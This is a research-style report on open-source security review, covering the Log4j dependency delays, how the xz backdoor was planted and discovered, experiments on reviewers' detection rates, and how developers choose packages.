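Around 7,000 of the original 35,863 affected packages named Log4j as a direct dependency. The rest, about 80%, received it through another package. For most of the affected packages, Log4j was five levels down in the dependency chain, and for some it was nine.

Deep dependency chains slow repair because Java packages typically specify one exact version of each package they need. Suppose package A needs B, B needs C, C needs D, D needs E, and E needs Log4j 2.14.1. A new Log4j changes nothing for A until E's maintainer publishes a release that requires it, D's maintainer publishes one that requires the new E, and so on up to A. That takes five releases by five maintainers. If each takes a week, A is safe five weeks after Log4j is, and one maintainer who has lost interest can block every package above theirs.

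As a shortcut, A's maintainer can list the fixed Log4j as a direct dependency. This overrides the old version because Java's tools use whichever version of a package appears earliest in the graph. But the maintainer has to know that A depends on Log4j, five levels down.

JavaScript developers more often declare a range of acceptable versions, so the next build picks up a fix automatically. Google points out that it can pick up new problems the same way.

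Maintainers responded quickly by the standards of the field. Within a week, 4,620 packages, or 13% of the original count, had a fixed release, and by 19 December a quarter of the corrected total did. But only 48% of the packages affected by earlier critical flaws on Maven Central had ever been fixed, so Google expected the remaining Log4Shell fixes to take years.

Log4j also sits inside finished products that never pass through a registry, and their owners often did not know it was there. Software bills of materials, which list a product's components, should have helped, but no group using them told the Board that it had found vulnerable copies that way. The Board called Log4j an "endemic vulnerability" and expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for perhaps a decade or longer, into the 2030s.

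## How did the xz backdoor get past review, and what caught it?

Heartbleed and Log4Shell were mistakes, and the people who reviewed OpenSSL and Log4j were trying to keep flaws out. In 2024, one of the two maintainers of xz, a widely used set of compression tools, deliberately added a backdoor to it.

The backdoor was in liblzma, the part of xz that other programs load for compression. It targeted OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to remote machines. On an affected server, anyone holding the attacker's private key could have run any command without logging in.

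### A tired volunteer and a helpful newcomer

Lasse Collin designed the xz format, with help from others, between 2005 and 2008, and he maintained the software without pay. By 2021 development had nearly stopped.

*Timeline of the xz open source attack* (Cox, 2024) reconstructs what happened next from public emails and project records. On 29 October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project's mailing list a small settings file for text editors. More patches followed, and they look harmless even in retrospect.

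In April 2022 an account named Jigar Kumar began complaining that Collin had not accepted one of Tan's patches, although Collin had already accepted four others. In May an account named Dennis Ens asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of xz. Kumar answered in June that there would be no progress without a new maintainer. Collin replied that he had not lost interest, but that long-term mental health problems limited what he could do and that xz was "an unpaid hobby project". Ens expressed sympathy and, in the same message, suggested that Collin hand the project over. Eight days later Collin wrote that Tan was practically a co-maintainer already.

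Kumar and Ens were probably invented. According to The Intercept (2024), the accounts that complained had no online presence beyond these exchanges. *Assessing the Y, and How, of the XZ Utils incident*, published on Kaspersky's Securelist, notes that Tan, Kumar and Ens made similar spelling and grammar mistakes. But Przymus and Durieux (2025), in *Wolves in the Repository*, looked for direct links between the accounts and found none. Maintainers of popular packages routinely get rude demands from strangers, so Collin had little reason to be suspicious at the time.

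Control then passed to Tan in small steps. By the end of 2022 Tan could add changes to the code directly. Collin built a release in January 2023, and Tan built the next one in March. Tan also created, and therefore owned, the project's home on GitHub, a site that hosts code. In January 2024 Tan moved the project's website there.

### Eight malicious commits

Przymus and Durieux collected 1,020 commits (recorded changes to the code), 2,944 GitHub events and 307 mailing-list messages, and labelled 91,263 changed lines by type. They put Tan's involvement at 2.6 years, although the first and last dates they give are about 2.4 years apart.

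Only eight of the 1,020 commits contained malicious code. Someone who picked 50 at random would have had about a one in three chance of including at least one of the eight.

The rest of Tan's work looked like that of a keen volunteer. Tan reviewed other people's code competently, answered users' questions and announced releases. Most of the lines Tan changed were documentation and translation, which earn credit in a project without attracting much scrutiny. Tan translated into so many languages that Przymus and Durieux suspect Tan used automatic tools or copied from other projects.

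They concede that hindsight may have shaped their reading of Tan's motives. They also could not see private messages, and Collin said much of Tan's early help came off the mailing list. Some of their dates differ from Cox's. For example, they put the first malicious commit on 22 January 2024, while Cox puts it on 23 February. Collin has said he is writing his own account.

### Where the code was

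The payload, the compiled code that carried out the attack, was in the public repository, inside files that looked like test data. A compression library needs such files, including damaged ones, to check that it handles bad input. A note in the repository, written long before Tan arrived, explained that people had made many of them by hand and that no better "source code" for them existed. A reviewer who opened one would have seen the meaningless bytes they expected.

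The payload did nothing until a build script unpacked it and built it into liblzma. That script was only in the release archives for versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, which Tan created and signed. Collin, posting as Larhzu, confirms in *xz backdoor* (2024) that it was never in the repository. Archives for projects like xz normally include build scripts that the repository lacks, so an extra one did not look suspicious.

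The repository therefore contained the payload but nothing that used it. The trigger was in the release archive, as a small change to a kind of script that few people read. It also worked only when someone built xz as a package for certain distributions, so a developer who compiled the same archive normally got a library without the backdoor.

Tan had also changed how OSS-Fuzz tested xz. OSS-Fuzz is a Google service that continuously fuzzes open-source projects and reports failures to their maintainers. In March 2023 Tan had its xz reports sent to Tan's own address. In July Tan turned off ifunc in the fuzzing builds, claiming that it conflicted with AddressSanitizer, the tool that turns bad memory reads into crashes. Ifunc lets a library choose, when a program starts, the version of a function that suits the processor. An account named Hans Jansen had contributed xz's ifunc code two weeks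 earlier, and the backdoor later used ifunc to gain control.

Cox thinks the July change may have been innocuous on its own. A participant on Openwall's security mailing list (2024) suspects that the attacker also wanted an excuse for a setting that would keep the backdoor out of the fuzzing builds. I doubt the change mattered much to the outcome, because OSS-Fuzz normally builds from a project's repository, which never contained the trigger, so its builds of xz would probably have been clean anyway.

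### The link from OpenSSH to xz

OpenSSH does not use xz itself, but decisions by two other groups brought xz code into sshd, the OpenSSH program that waits for logins.

On most Linux distributions, a program called systemd starts the other services and needs to know when each has finished starting. Debian, Fedora and some other distributions modified sshd to notify systemd through systemd's own library, libsystemd. That library also loaded liblzma, which the notification didn't need, so sshd loaded liblzma every time it started on these systems.

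A library runs inside the program that loads it, with the same powers. Once liblzma was inside sshd, the backdoor could replace a function that sshd uses to check a visitor's key. Distributions that did not modify sshd, such as Arch Linux and Gentoo, were not exposed in this way.

OpenSSH's developers had no reason to review xz, and neither Collin nor systemd's developers had added anything to sshd. The packagers who modified sshd only wanted it to notify systemd when it had started. After the disclosure, someone on a Fedora mailing list asked why libsystemd, which so many network services use, pulled in three compression libraries. Anyone with an affected system could have asked this earlier, since a standard command lists the libraries a program loads.

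On 29 February 2024, five days after Tan released 5.6.0, a developer proposed that libsystemd stop loading liblzma automatically, as part of a wider effort to cut its dependencies. The change would have defeated the attack, though the developer did not know about it. Cox found two public mentions of the idea from late January, and several people think it forced the attacker to hurry.

### Five weeks in circulation

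| Date in 2024 | Tan and apparent helpers | Everyone else |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 23–24 February | Tan added the payload and published 5.6.0 | Gentoo users began to see crashes, apparently from an ordinary bug |
| 26–29 February | Tan pressed Fedora to update | Debian added 5.6.0 to its development version; a developer proposed the change to libsystemd |
| 4–9 March | Tan published a false explanation for memory errors, then 5.6.1 | Fedora worked around the errors; systemd accepted the change |
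| 25–28 March | Hans Jansen and two new accounts urged Debian to take 5.6.1; Tan asked Ubuntu to do the same | Debian took 5.6.1, then withdrew it a day later |

The memory errors gave other people a chance to find the backdoor. Valgrind, which checks running programs for improper memory use, detected liblzma writing to memory where it should not. On 4 March, Richard Jones, who works on Fedora, recorded a workaround in Red Hat's *Invalid writes regression in liblzma.so* (2024). He disabled ifunc, as Tan had requested for the fuzzing builds. If the suspicion about that setting is right, Fedora briefly disabled the backdoor without knowing it existed.

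Jones later told a Fedora mailing list (2024) that Jia Tan had been "very insistent" about updating, and that Fedora's packagers had reported the Valgrind errors to Tan. This is how Raymond expected open source to handle a bug. Users reported a symptom to the person who knew the code best, who quickly produced an explanation and a new version, but that person had planted the bug.

The false explanation worked, and it gave distributions a reason to update quickly. By late March, the accounts pressing Debian to update were presenting 5.6.1 as the fix for the Valgrind errors. One Debian contributor objected to a new version arriving in this way, and an account that Securelist considers probably fake urged everyone to skip the "policy debate" and fix the problem.

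### What Andres Freund noticed

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, was measuring whether a colleague's patch made PostgreSQL slower by 1 or 2%, not reviewing xz. He needed an otherwise idle machine for this, and he noticed sshd using a surprising amount of processor time.

The machine was open to the internet, where automated scanners constantly try to log in with made-up usernames. sshd should reject these attempts using very little CPU time. Freund ran a profiler, which records where a program spends its time, and found that sshd was spending much of it in liblzma, a compression library, in code whose function names were missing. He knew that logging in should not involve compression.

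Then he remembered the Valgrind errors. His automated PostgreSQL tests had started failing in late February after some packages were updated. He had looked into it, but the build scripts were too convoluted to work through in the time he had, so he gave up and suppressed the warning.

Freund measured the half-second login delay only after he had become suspicious. In The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *Behind the Scenes of the XZ vuln* (2024), he calls the popular story that he noticed it when he logged in a myth. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, reports that a failed login took 0.807 seconds with the new liblzma and 0.299 seconds without it. The backdoor switched itself off under many of the conditions in which an investigator would examine it, so he could use the delay to tell whether it was active.

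The difference between repository and archive misled Freund too. He rebuilt xz from the repository, found nothing wrong, and concluded that someone had compromised Debian's package. He found the trigger only when he checked the archives that the xz project itself published. He had also noticed that the project had added test files, which no test used, just before a release. He reported the backdoor privately on 28 March and publicly the next day.

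By then the backdoor had reached the testing versions of several distributions and openSUSE Tumbleweed, which updates continuously, but not the stable versions that most servers run. LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure* reported that the backdoor was apparently discovered before anyone could use it, and Przymus and Durieux know of no case in which it was used.

### Did openness work, or was it luck?

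A co-founder of Tidelift, a company with a commercial interest in open source, argued two weeks later that "xz shows the open source model working". On this view, an outsider found the backdoor because the code was open to inspection, and the same infiltration of a company's private code would have been far less likely to be discovered before it did damage.

Openness did help with the diagnosis. Freund could rebuild the package, compare the archive with the repository and read the history of every change without anyone's permission. After he published his findings, strangers took the payload apart within days. Przymus and Durieux counted 19 active developers on the project's GitHub pages in the last phase before the discovery and 322 people afterwards.

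But nobody found the backdoor by reading code. Freund started from unexplained processor use in a running program, which he could also have seen in a closed program. The comparison with companies is also hard to test, because nobody knows how many planted backdoors remain undiscovered in open or closed software.

Freund himself stressed luck, writing as andresfreund (2024) in *A backdoor in xz* that the discovery "Really required a lot of coincidences". He had quietened the machine for a benchmark, he had turned off a processor feature that would have made the spikes shorter, and strangers were trying to log in. He had also failed to solve the same problem a month earlier, and was not sure he would have succeeded the second time without remembering that attempt.

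The attacker made mistakes as well. The delay came from the elaborate steps the backdoor took to hide the names of the functions it was looking for. Freund told Oxide and Friends (2024), another podcast, that with less concealment the backdoor would have been too fast for him to notice. He suspects that the attacker rushed because of the change to libsystemd. If he is right, an effort to cut dependencies deserves some of the credit, though nobody can check this without the attacker's account.

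I think luck explains the detection better than openness does, and openness explains what followed. But Freund also needed his experience with the kernel, libraries and databases to recognize that liblzma should not be involved in a login. Someone who read only the xz code could not have made that judgement, because it depends on knowing how packages behave together.

The backdoor lasted 33 days, from the release of 5.6.0 to Freund's private report. Raymond had thought a back door in Apache was unlikely to survive four days. He had expected back doors to stand out in source code, but most of this one was not in source code.

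### Which conditions failed

All four conditions from the start of this report failed, and the lack of good faith made the other three failures worse. Tan was the reviewer, the release manager and one of the people who received bug reports. Collin was still active and took part in many commits during the last phase, but he trusted Tan. Raymond's account relies on a small core that sees every change, and in this case one of its two members was hostile.

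The xz repository had a small community. Few people read its code, and even fewer read the build scripts in release archives. A member of the Fedora mailing list observed that the project's other developer did not seem to be reviewing Tan's changes.

More readers would not have helped much, because Tan had hidden the payload in test data, where it was very hard to recognise. If each reader had a one in 10,000 chance of noticing it, fifty independent readers would still miss it 99.5% of the time, and it would take about 6,900 to make detection more likely than not. The true chance is unknown, but the payload was a block of bytes that nobody expected to understand, whereas Heartbleed was a missing check in readable code.

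Reviewers failed to connect the relevant pieces in two places. Within xz, the payload and its trigger were in different copies of the code. Across packages, sshd reached liblzma through one group's modification and another group's library. With Log4Shell, nobody had put together the relevant public facts, but the xz attacker had connected the pieces and planned around reviewers' failure to do so.

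### Who did it, and what is left

Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was. Tan's GitHub account dates from January 2021 and was used to contribute more than 500 patches to several projects.

Securelist considers three explanations for Tan's identity: a small team, one person running several identities, or a genuine contributor whom a team recruited or pressured in early 2024. The third would explain why Tan made the malicious commits at unusual hours, but haste or a different person using the account would also explain it.

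Commit time stamps have not settled the matter either. In *Analysis on who is Jia Tan, and who he could work for*, Colomar (2024) suspected that a few commits stamped UTC+2 or UTC+3 dated from visits to an intelligence agency. Another developer, Joey Hess, objected that Collin had entered many of those commits into the repository. Collin is Finnish, and Finland uses UTC+2 in winter and UTC+3 in summer, so the stamps may be his.

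The Nightly, an Australian news outlet, reported that a man it described as the son of a senior Chinese official had claimed responsibility. Nobody appears to have corroborated this.

Collin reviewed almost three years of Tan's work and published clean releases on 29 May 2024. Some copies of the backdoor remain in Docker images, ready-made software environments that people download and build on. *Persistent Risk* (August 2025), by the security company Binarly, listed 12 Debian images on the public site Docker Hub that still contained it, and more than 35 in all, including images built on top of those 12. Binarly searched only a small part of the site and only Debian-based images, so the real number is probably higher.

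Binarly asked Debian's maintainers to remove the images. TechRadar's *Docker could still be hosting a whole load of potentially malicious images* reports that they declined because the images were out of date. The danger is small, since an attacker would need the private key and a network connection to a container that was running sshd. But the maintainers' reason is weaker for the images built on top of Debian's, because four of those that Binarly listed were still the newest version their publishers offered.

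## How many flaws do reviewers find, and do more reviewers help?

Heartbleed, Log4Shell and the xz backdoor became famous because review failed, so they cannot show how often it succeeds. When a reviewer catches a missing length check before release, the author fixes it and hardly anyone outside the project hears about it.

Reviewers' success rate can be calculated only if the total number of flaws is known. Researchers know this number if they plant the flaws themselves, but the reviewers in these studies are usually volunteers reading a stranger's code for a small reward. In real projects the reviews are genuine, but the records contain only the flaws that somebody eventually found.

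### Planted flaws

Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, asked 146 people to review a change of about 140 lines to a Java program that manages employees' holidays. Of the reviewers, 105 had at least three years of professional programming experience. The researchers did not at first tell any of the reviewers that the study was about security.

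Each participant got one of two versions. In one, the program pasted an employee's ID into a database query without checking it, which allows SQL injection. In the other, the program accepted a number without checking its range, so a user could profit by entering a negative one. That flaw closely resembles Heartbleed, in which the server used a length supplied by the client without checking it.

Of the 80 reviewers given the SQL injection flaw, 52 found it (65%), compared with 14 of the 66 given the unchecked number (21%, although the paper's text gives 18%). Both flaws come from trusting outside input, and the same principle fixes both. But SQL injection is widely taught, and the reviewers who caught it mostly said it was common and easy to notice.

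The researchers then told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without naming the type, and invited those who had missed it to look again. Another 13 people found the SQL injection and another 7 found the unchecked number. Of the 146 participants, 60 still missed the flaw, including 45 who had the code with the unchecked number. Eight people said they missed it because they mistook an ordinary bug for the vulnerability. The researchers had planted that bug to check that participants were making an effort.

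Real reviewers don't know in advance that a flaw exists. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) tested a more realistic instruction in a study of 150 people. They planted two flaws in one change: the program put sensitive user data into an error message, and it protected passwords with MD5, which attackers have long known how to break. Some reviewers got no special instruction. The others were told that the researchers were interested in security issues, and some of them also had to work through a checklist.

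| Instruction | Reviewers | Found the data leak | Found the weak password protection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security issues | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Look for security issues, with a general checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Look for security issues, with a checklist tailored to this change | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

According to the abstract, asking reviewers to pay attention to security makes detection eight times more probable. This overstates the effect, because eight is a ratio of odds. Of the 33 reviewers who were not given this instruction, 8 found at least one flaw (odds of 8 to 25, or 0.32). Of the 117 who were, 84 found at least one (odds of 84 to 33, or 2.55). The detection rate itself tripled, from 24% to 72%, which is still a very large effect for one sentence of instruction.

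The checklists added no significant benefit, even the one written with these two flaws in mind. Most of the checklist users who missed the weak password protection blamed a lack of knowledge. One had thought during the review that MD5 "was a good choice". The only uninstructed reviewer who noticed the data leak worked at a bank that sends its staff warning emails about that kind of mistake.

Few reviewers seem to think of security on their own. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) reports a survey in which most developers did not mention security until the researchers brought it up.

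Reviewers miss many flaws even when they know they are looking for security problems. Both studies cite an earlier experiment in which researchers hired 30 developers to examine a small web application for security problems. None of the developers found all seven known flaws. The more experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate, and those who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones, which someone then has to check.

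Volunteers in an online experiment may try less hard than they would on their own project, and they don't know the code. But each of them reviewed a short change that contained a flaw, whereas a maintainer may review hundreds of harmless changes before finding a dangerous one. It is hard to say which effect is larger, so the comparisons between groups are more trustworthy than the absolute rates.

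### How many reviewers would that take?

These rates can replace the invented ones in the earlier formula, (1−p)^n, for the chance that n independent readers all miss a flaw. The last column shows how many reviewers would bring that chance below one in a hundred.

| Flaw | Instruction | Chance that one reviewer finds it | Reviewers needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SQL injection | None | 65% | 5 |
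| Unchecked number | None | 21% | 20 |
| Weak password protection | None | 21% | 20 |
| Weak password protection | Look for security issues | 61% | 5 |
| Data leak | None | 3% | 150 |
| Data leak | Look for security issues | 46% | 8 |

By this estimate, eight people looking for security problems are as good as 150 who are just reviewing the code. The figure of 150 is very rough because it depends on the one bank employee. Without that person, the estimated chance would have been zero, and no number of reviewers would have been enough.

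Robert Glass claims that the benefit of extra reviewers shrinks sharply after the first few. The table shows this pattern for the SQL injection, which one reviewer finds 65% of the time, two find 88% of the time and three find 96% of the time, so a fourth can add at most 4 percentage points. For the data leak, when reviewers get no instruction, the tenth adds about 2 percentage points, nearly as much as the first, who adds 3. Glass's claim therefore fits flaws that most reviewers would recognise. For an obscure flaw, the benefit of each extra reviewer shrinks slowly, but it starts so low that no project would pay for it.

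### More authors, more flaws

Projects don't hand the same file to 150 reviewers, so evidence about larger numbers of reviewers has to come from project records. Andrew Meneely and Laurie Williams tested the many-eyes claim on the Linux kernel in 2009. The Rochester Institute of Technology's *Publications* page gives the abstracts of that study and several later ones. Files that nine or more developers had changed were 16 times more likely to contain a vulnerability than files that fewer developers had changed. A follow-up in 2010 added PHP, a programming language for websites, and Wireshark, a tool for examining network traffic. In all three projects, files that at least six developers had changed were at least four times more likely to be vulnerable.

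In his 2011 dissertation, *Investigating the Relationship between Developer Collaboration and Software Security*, Meneely counted the developers and changes for each file in the 16 to 24 months before a release, then checked which files later needed a security fix. He called the remaining files "neutral" because nobody could know that they were free of flaws.

| Average per file | Linux kernel | PHP | Wireshark |
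| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developers, vulnerable files | 5.0 | 6 | 6 |
| Developers, neutral files | 2.2 | 1 | 3 |
| Changes, vulnerable files | 14.2 | 18 | 13 |
| Changes, neutral files | 4.0 | 2 | 4 |

About 44% of the kernel files with nine or more developers were vulnerable, against about 3% of the rest, which on its face is evidence against the many-eyes claim. However, very few files had that many developers, and examining only those would have missed more than nine-tenths of the vulnerable files.

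It is also doubtful that the extra developers caused the flaws. In the table, vulnerable files had about three to nine times as many changes as neutral ones, and each change is a chance to make a mistake. Suppose every change has a 1% chance of introducing a vulnerability, whoever makes it. A file with 4 changes then has about a 4% chance of being vulnerable, and a file with 14 changes has about a 13% chance. The file with 14 changes will normally have had more authors too. Someone who compared only the number of authors would conclude that having more of them more than triples the risk, although in this example the number of authors has no effect.

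Meneely's figures suggest that the number of changes matters in much the same way. Of the kernel files with 33 or more changes, 36% were vulnerable, a figure that ignores who made the changes. Other causes could produce the same pattern. Files with difficult or important code need more developers, and attackers and security researchers search them harder and so find more of their flaws. Meneely ruled out the possibility that the fixes themselves brought in the extra developers, because he counted developers before the release and fixes after it.

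Another problem with using these results against Raymond is that they count people who changed a file, while his crowd consisted mostly of people who used the program, tested it or read its code. Someone who reads a file and finds nothing wrong does not appear in the records of changes.

### Counting reviewers instead of authors

In 2014 Meneely and colleagues examined 159,254 code reviews in Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, and 667 vulnerabilities found after release. According to RIT, files that more developers had reviewed were more likely to be vulnerable, even after allowing for file size. The researchers call this result counter-intuitive.

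This result has the same weakness as the one about authors. A project would sensibly assign more reviewers to its most dangerous code, so the extra reviewers may not be causing the vulnerabilities. A more useful finding is that files were less likely to be vulnerable if their reviewers had previously taken part in reviews that fixed vulnerabilities. The study also identifies reviewers' unfamiliarity with their collaborators as a risk.

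Other studies are more favorable to review. Braz and colleagues cite Thompson and Wagner, who studied more than three thousand open-source projects and concluded that code review reduces security bugs. This is compatible with the Chromium result. Projects that review more of their code may well have fewer flaws, while within any one project the riskiest files attract the most reviewers. Separating the two effects would require randomly assigning different numbers of reviewers to similar changes.

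Di Biase and colleagues, also cited by Braz's group, found that only about 1% of review comments in Chromium dealt with potential security flaws. That alone does not prove that reviewers neglect security, because most changes may have no such flaws. But together with the experiment in which 3% of uninstructed reviewers noticed a data leak, it makes neglect quite likely.

The Chromium records also bear on Raymond's original evidence, that Linux rarely crashed. Camilo, Meneely and Nagappan compared 374,686 ordinary bugs with 703 vulnerabilities across five Chromium releases. They found only a weak association between the two, and the files with the most bugs for their size were not those with the most vulnerabilities. A project could therefore get very good at finding ordinary bugs, as Raymond described, without learning much about where its security flaws are.

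### Flaws that no single change contains

Reviewers today mostly look at one change at a time, but some flaws arise from several changes together. In 2013 Meneely and colleagues traced 68 vulnerabilities in the Apache web server to the 124 changes that had produced them, spread over 17 years. Since there were almost twice as many changes as vulnerabilities, some of the flaws must have taken more than one change to produce. Log4Shell arose in a similar way in Log4j, when a harmless-looking patch interacted with older code.

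The changes that contributed to a vulnerability involved more than twice as much rewriting as other changes, even relative to the amount of code, and were twice as likely to come from a developer who was new to that code. Apache's reviewers could have used both facts to decide which changes to examine more closely.

Meneely's dissertation also measured how groups of developers connect. He linked two developers if they had changed the same file within a month of each other, then looked for files that were among the few links between otherwise separate groups. In all three projects, these files were more likely to be vulnerable. In the kernel, vulnerable files averaged 124 on this measure of bridging, and neutral files averaged 18.

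Meneely reads this as support for the many-eyes claim, arguing that the groups were not sharing what they knew. That is plausible, and it would be a single-project version of the failure to combine knowledge across packages. But a file that two separate groups need is probably an interface between their parts of the program, and bugs cluster at interfaces anyway.

### How long flaws stay hidden

If the many-eyes claim is right, flaws should at least be short-lived. Heartbleed lasted two years and Log4Shell more than eight, but these are famous cases and may not be typical. Two of the kernel studies allow a broader check because they counted vulnerable files in the same release at different times.

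*Evaluating a Suite of Developer Activity Metrics as Measures of Security Vulnerabilities* (Meneely and Williams, 2008) examines the Linux kernel that Red Hat shipped in February 2005. By July 2008, reported security flaws had been traced to 205 of its files. Meneely's later count, which ran to February 2010, found 284. So at least 79 files, more than a quarter of the later total, had flaws that nobody had reported after almost three and a half years. The true number is larger, since people kept searching after 2010. These flaws went unreported even though the Linux kernel has probably had more readers than almost any other open code.

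In the first count, developers had changed every vulnerable file during the roughly 15 months before the kernel's release. The second count, which included later discoveries, found 21 vulnerable files that nobody had changed in that time. People seem to look first at code that is changing, so flaws in old, settled code take longer to find.

*Bug finding is slow in spite of many eyeballs* (2015), written from inside the curl project, reviews the security record of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. curl received twice as many security reports in 2014 as in 2013, and half of all its reports had arrived in the last two years. The amount of code had grown fairly steadily, so new code cannot explain the jump. The post suggests that more people were looking at the code, or perhaps that users were paying more attention to problems. Reports of flaws in OpenSSL also rose after Heartbleed,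 probably for the same reason.

The post also observes that the average age of curl's flaws was rising more slowly than the age of the project. This would happen even if nobody got better at finding flaws. Suppose a project adds flaws at a steady rate and people find only a few of them, regardless of age. After ten years the flaws in the code are on average five years old, and after twenty years they are ten years old, so their average age rises by six months a year.

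Another problem with any average lifetime is that it includes only flaws that somebody has found. The flaws that stay hidden longest are left out until they are discovered, so published lifetimes are too short by an amount nobody can calculate.

### Is closed code any different?

Companies rarely publish which flaws their reviewers missed, so a direct comparison is difficult, but researchers have found the crowding pattern in private code too. Meneely and Williams describe a study of Windows Vista in which Pinzger and colleagues found that code was more prone to failure when many developers had worked on it, especially developers who were also busy with many other parts. Meneely found that patterns of collaboration also predicted failures in a networking product from Nortel, a telecommunications company. One model selected a fifth of the files, which contained 58% of the failures. The best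 possible selection would have contained 61%.

More encouragingly, a study covering five years of a Cisco networking product found that larger teams and steady growth were associated with better quality later on, while accelerating growth was associated with worse quality. This agrees with Brooks's warning about adding people in a hurry and suggests that team size matters less than how quickly people join.

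All three studies concern failures in general rather than security flaws, and none compares similar open and closed programs. Still, they make it unlikely that crowded files are peculiar to open source, which weakens the case for using them as an argument against it or an excuse for it.

### Reading and recognition

Defenders of the many-eyes claim argued after 2014 that nobody had read the code. Jim Zemlin, who ran the Linux Foundation, said in Internet News' *Linus' Law is Alive and Well for Software Security* that "the eyeballs weren't really looking". The experiments make that defence harder to accept as it stands, because every participant was looking at the code, yet most missed the flaws when they had no instruction about security. For the many-eyes claim to hold, the code has to be read by people looking for security problems, a much smaller group than people who read code.

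Open projects also have little control over what that group reads. In the talk *Crowdsourcing security*, Percival, who develops the backup service Tarsnap, describes crowdsourced review as casual, with people looking at what interests them. A project can attract them with small rewards. Percival compares bug-hunting to gambling, and thinks skilled developers will do it for about $10 an hour if they believe they are winning prizes. But a project can't fire volunteers for skipping the dull parts, which included heartbeat messages and lookups in log files.

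Inattention to security cannot be the whole reason reviewers miss flaws, because more than two-thirds of those given the code with the unchecked number still missed it after learning that the code was vulnerable. Reviewers also have to recognise the flaw, and those who do tend to have met such flaws before, like the bank employee and the Chromium reviewers who had worked on earlier security fixes. Years of professional experience did not significantly predict success in either of Braz's experiments. In the 2021 experiment, reviewing code often and thinking about vulnerabilities while writing it were better predictors.

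If Heartbleed's missing length check was about as hard to see as the unchecked number, one ordinary reviewer had roughly a 21% chance of catching it, and two had roughly a 38% chance. OpenSSL's 2017 rule would then have improved the odds, but the flaw would still have got through more often than not. The real odds of catching it were probably lower, since encryption code in C is harder to read than the code of a holiday planner.

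## How do developers choose and vet the packages they use?

Unlike the reviewers in Braz's experiments, developers who install a package rarely look at its code. They usually judge it by signs such as download counts, documentation and the date of the last release, and then accept new versions as they arrive.

### What developers look at

For *Always Contribute Back*, Wermke, Klemmer and colleagues interviewed 25 developers, architects and engineers in 2022 about the open-source packages their companies use. Sixteen said they looked at popularity, such as downloads or GitHub stars. Eleven wanted a large, active community, ten wanted particular features, and ten looked at how recently the project had changed. These were the four most common answers, and a developer can check all four without opening the source code. Eight looked for a good security record.

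Sixteen companies had some policy on outside code, ranging from requiring approval for every package to expecting developers to avoid anything old. Three companies banned particular packages, often because of the licence. About half of the interviewees worked on projects where nobody had a security background. The researchers recruited people from a freelancing site and their own contacts, so these counts don't represent the profession.

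In an earlier survey they cite, 62% of the 115 respondents said that maturity and stability strongly influenced their choice, 51% said the same of documentation, 39% of security, 30% of popularity and 11% of how well the package was tested. Popularity came first in the interviews but much lower in the survey, perhaps because people use it to draw up a shortlist without thinking of it as a reason for their choice.

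Choosing packages by popularity makes sense if popular code has many readers, but few people seem to have read the vulnerable parts of OpenSSL and Log4j, which were about as popular as packages get. Signs of active maintenance can also mislead. Five interviewees ruled out projects that looked inactive, and xz looked inactive in 2021. Jia Tan then gave it regular releases, prompt answers and a second maintainer, so xz looked safer by these measures while the attacker was taking it over.

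### Popularity for sale

Tan earned a reputation by doing real work, but people can also buy one. GitHub users give stars to repositories they like, and sellers offer stars in batches of 50 or 100.

In *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024) searched GitHub's records from July 2019 to December 2024 for two patterns that sellers of fake stars find hard to avoid. One is an account that stars a single repository and does almost nothing else. The other is a group of at least 50 accounts and 10 repositories in which each repository gets stars from at least half of the accounts within 30 days. The researchers found 6.0 million suspicious stars.

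Fake accounts also star legitimate projects as camouflage. The researchers therefore kept only repositories where more than 50 suspicious stars arrived in one month and made up over half of that month's stars, and where over 10% of all stars were suspicious. That left 18,617 repositories. Nobody outside GitHub can prove that a particular star is fake, but 90% of these repositories had disappeared from the site by January 2025, compared with 5% of a random sample.

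In July 2024, about one in six of the repositories that gained at least 50 stars had a fake-star campaign. The danger to developers who choose packages by their stars is smaller than this figure suggests. Only 229 of the 18,617 repositories with such campaigns were linked from published packages. There were 738 of these packages, though links are optional, so the true numbers are somewhat higher. No other package depended on 70% of the 738. Most of the deleted repositories seem to have offered malware disguised as pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots.

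Even genuine stars are an imperfect measure of use, because they record attention. Studies that He and colleagues cite found only a moderate correlation between a project's stars and how much people use it.

### Has anyone else read the update?

A developer who doesn't read a package might hope that its maintainers read each other's changes. Imtiaz and Williams (2022), in *Are your dependencies code reviewed?*, tried to measure how often maintainers do this, using the latest ten updates of the 1,000 most downloaded packages in each of four registries. Their tool compared each published version with the previous one, traced the changed lines to the public repository and looked for evidence that someone other than the author had checked them. It failed on about a quarter of the updates, mostly because the project had not marked which point in its history a release came from.

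| Registry | Median share of an update that someone reviewed | Updates fully reviewed | Updates not reviewed at all | Updates with files missing from the repository |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crates.io (Rust) | 42.9% | 14.5% | 32.9% | 1.9% |
| npm (JavaScript) | 5.9% | 1.2% | 48.9% | 34.7% |
| PyPI (Python) | 52.7% | 24.3% | 30.0% | 34.3% |
| RubyGems (Ruby) | 31.0% | 5.1% | 31.3% | 6.0% |
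| All four | 27.2% | 11.0% | 36.5% | 20.1% |

A second person had reviewed all the code in only one update in nine. Review coverage tended to be either very high or very low. Imtiaz and Williams suggest that in many small projects the maintainers review outside contributions but leave their own changes unreviewed.

The npm figure is probably too low, because many npm packages contain JavaScript generated from another language, and the tool could not trace those files. But the tool can also overstate review, because it counts a change as reviewed if one account proposed it and another merged or committed it, whether or not the second person read it. About 40% of the changes it classed as reviewed qualified this way. By this standard, Tan's early patches count as reviewed because Collin committed them, and patches from outsiders count as reviewed if Tan accepted them.

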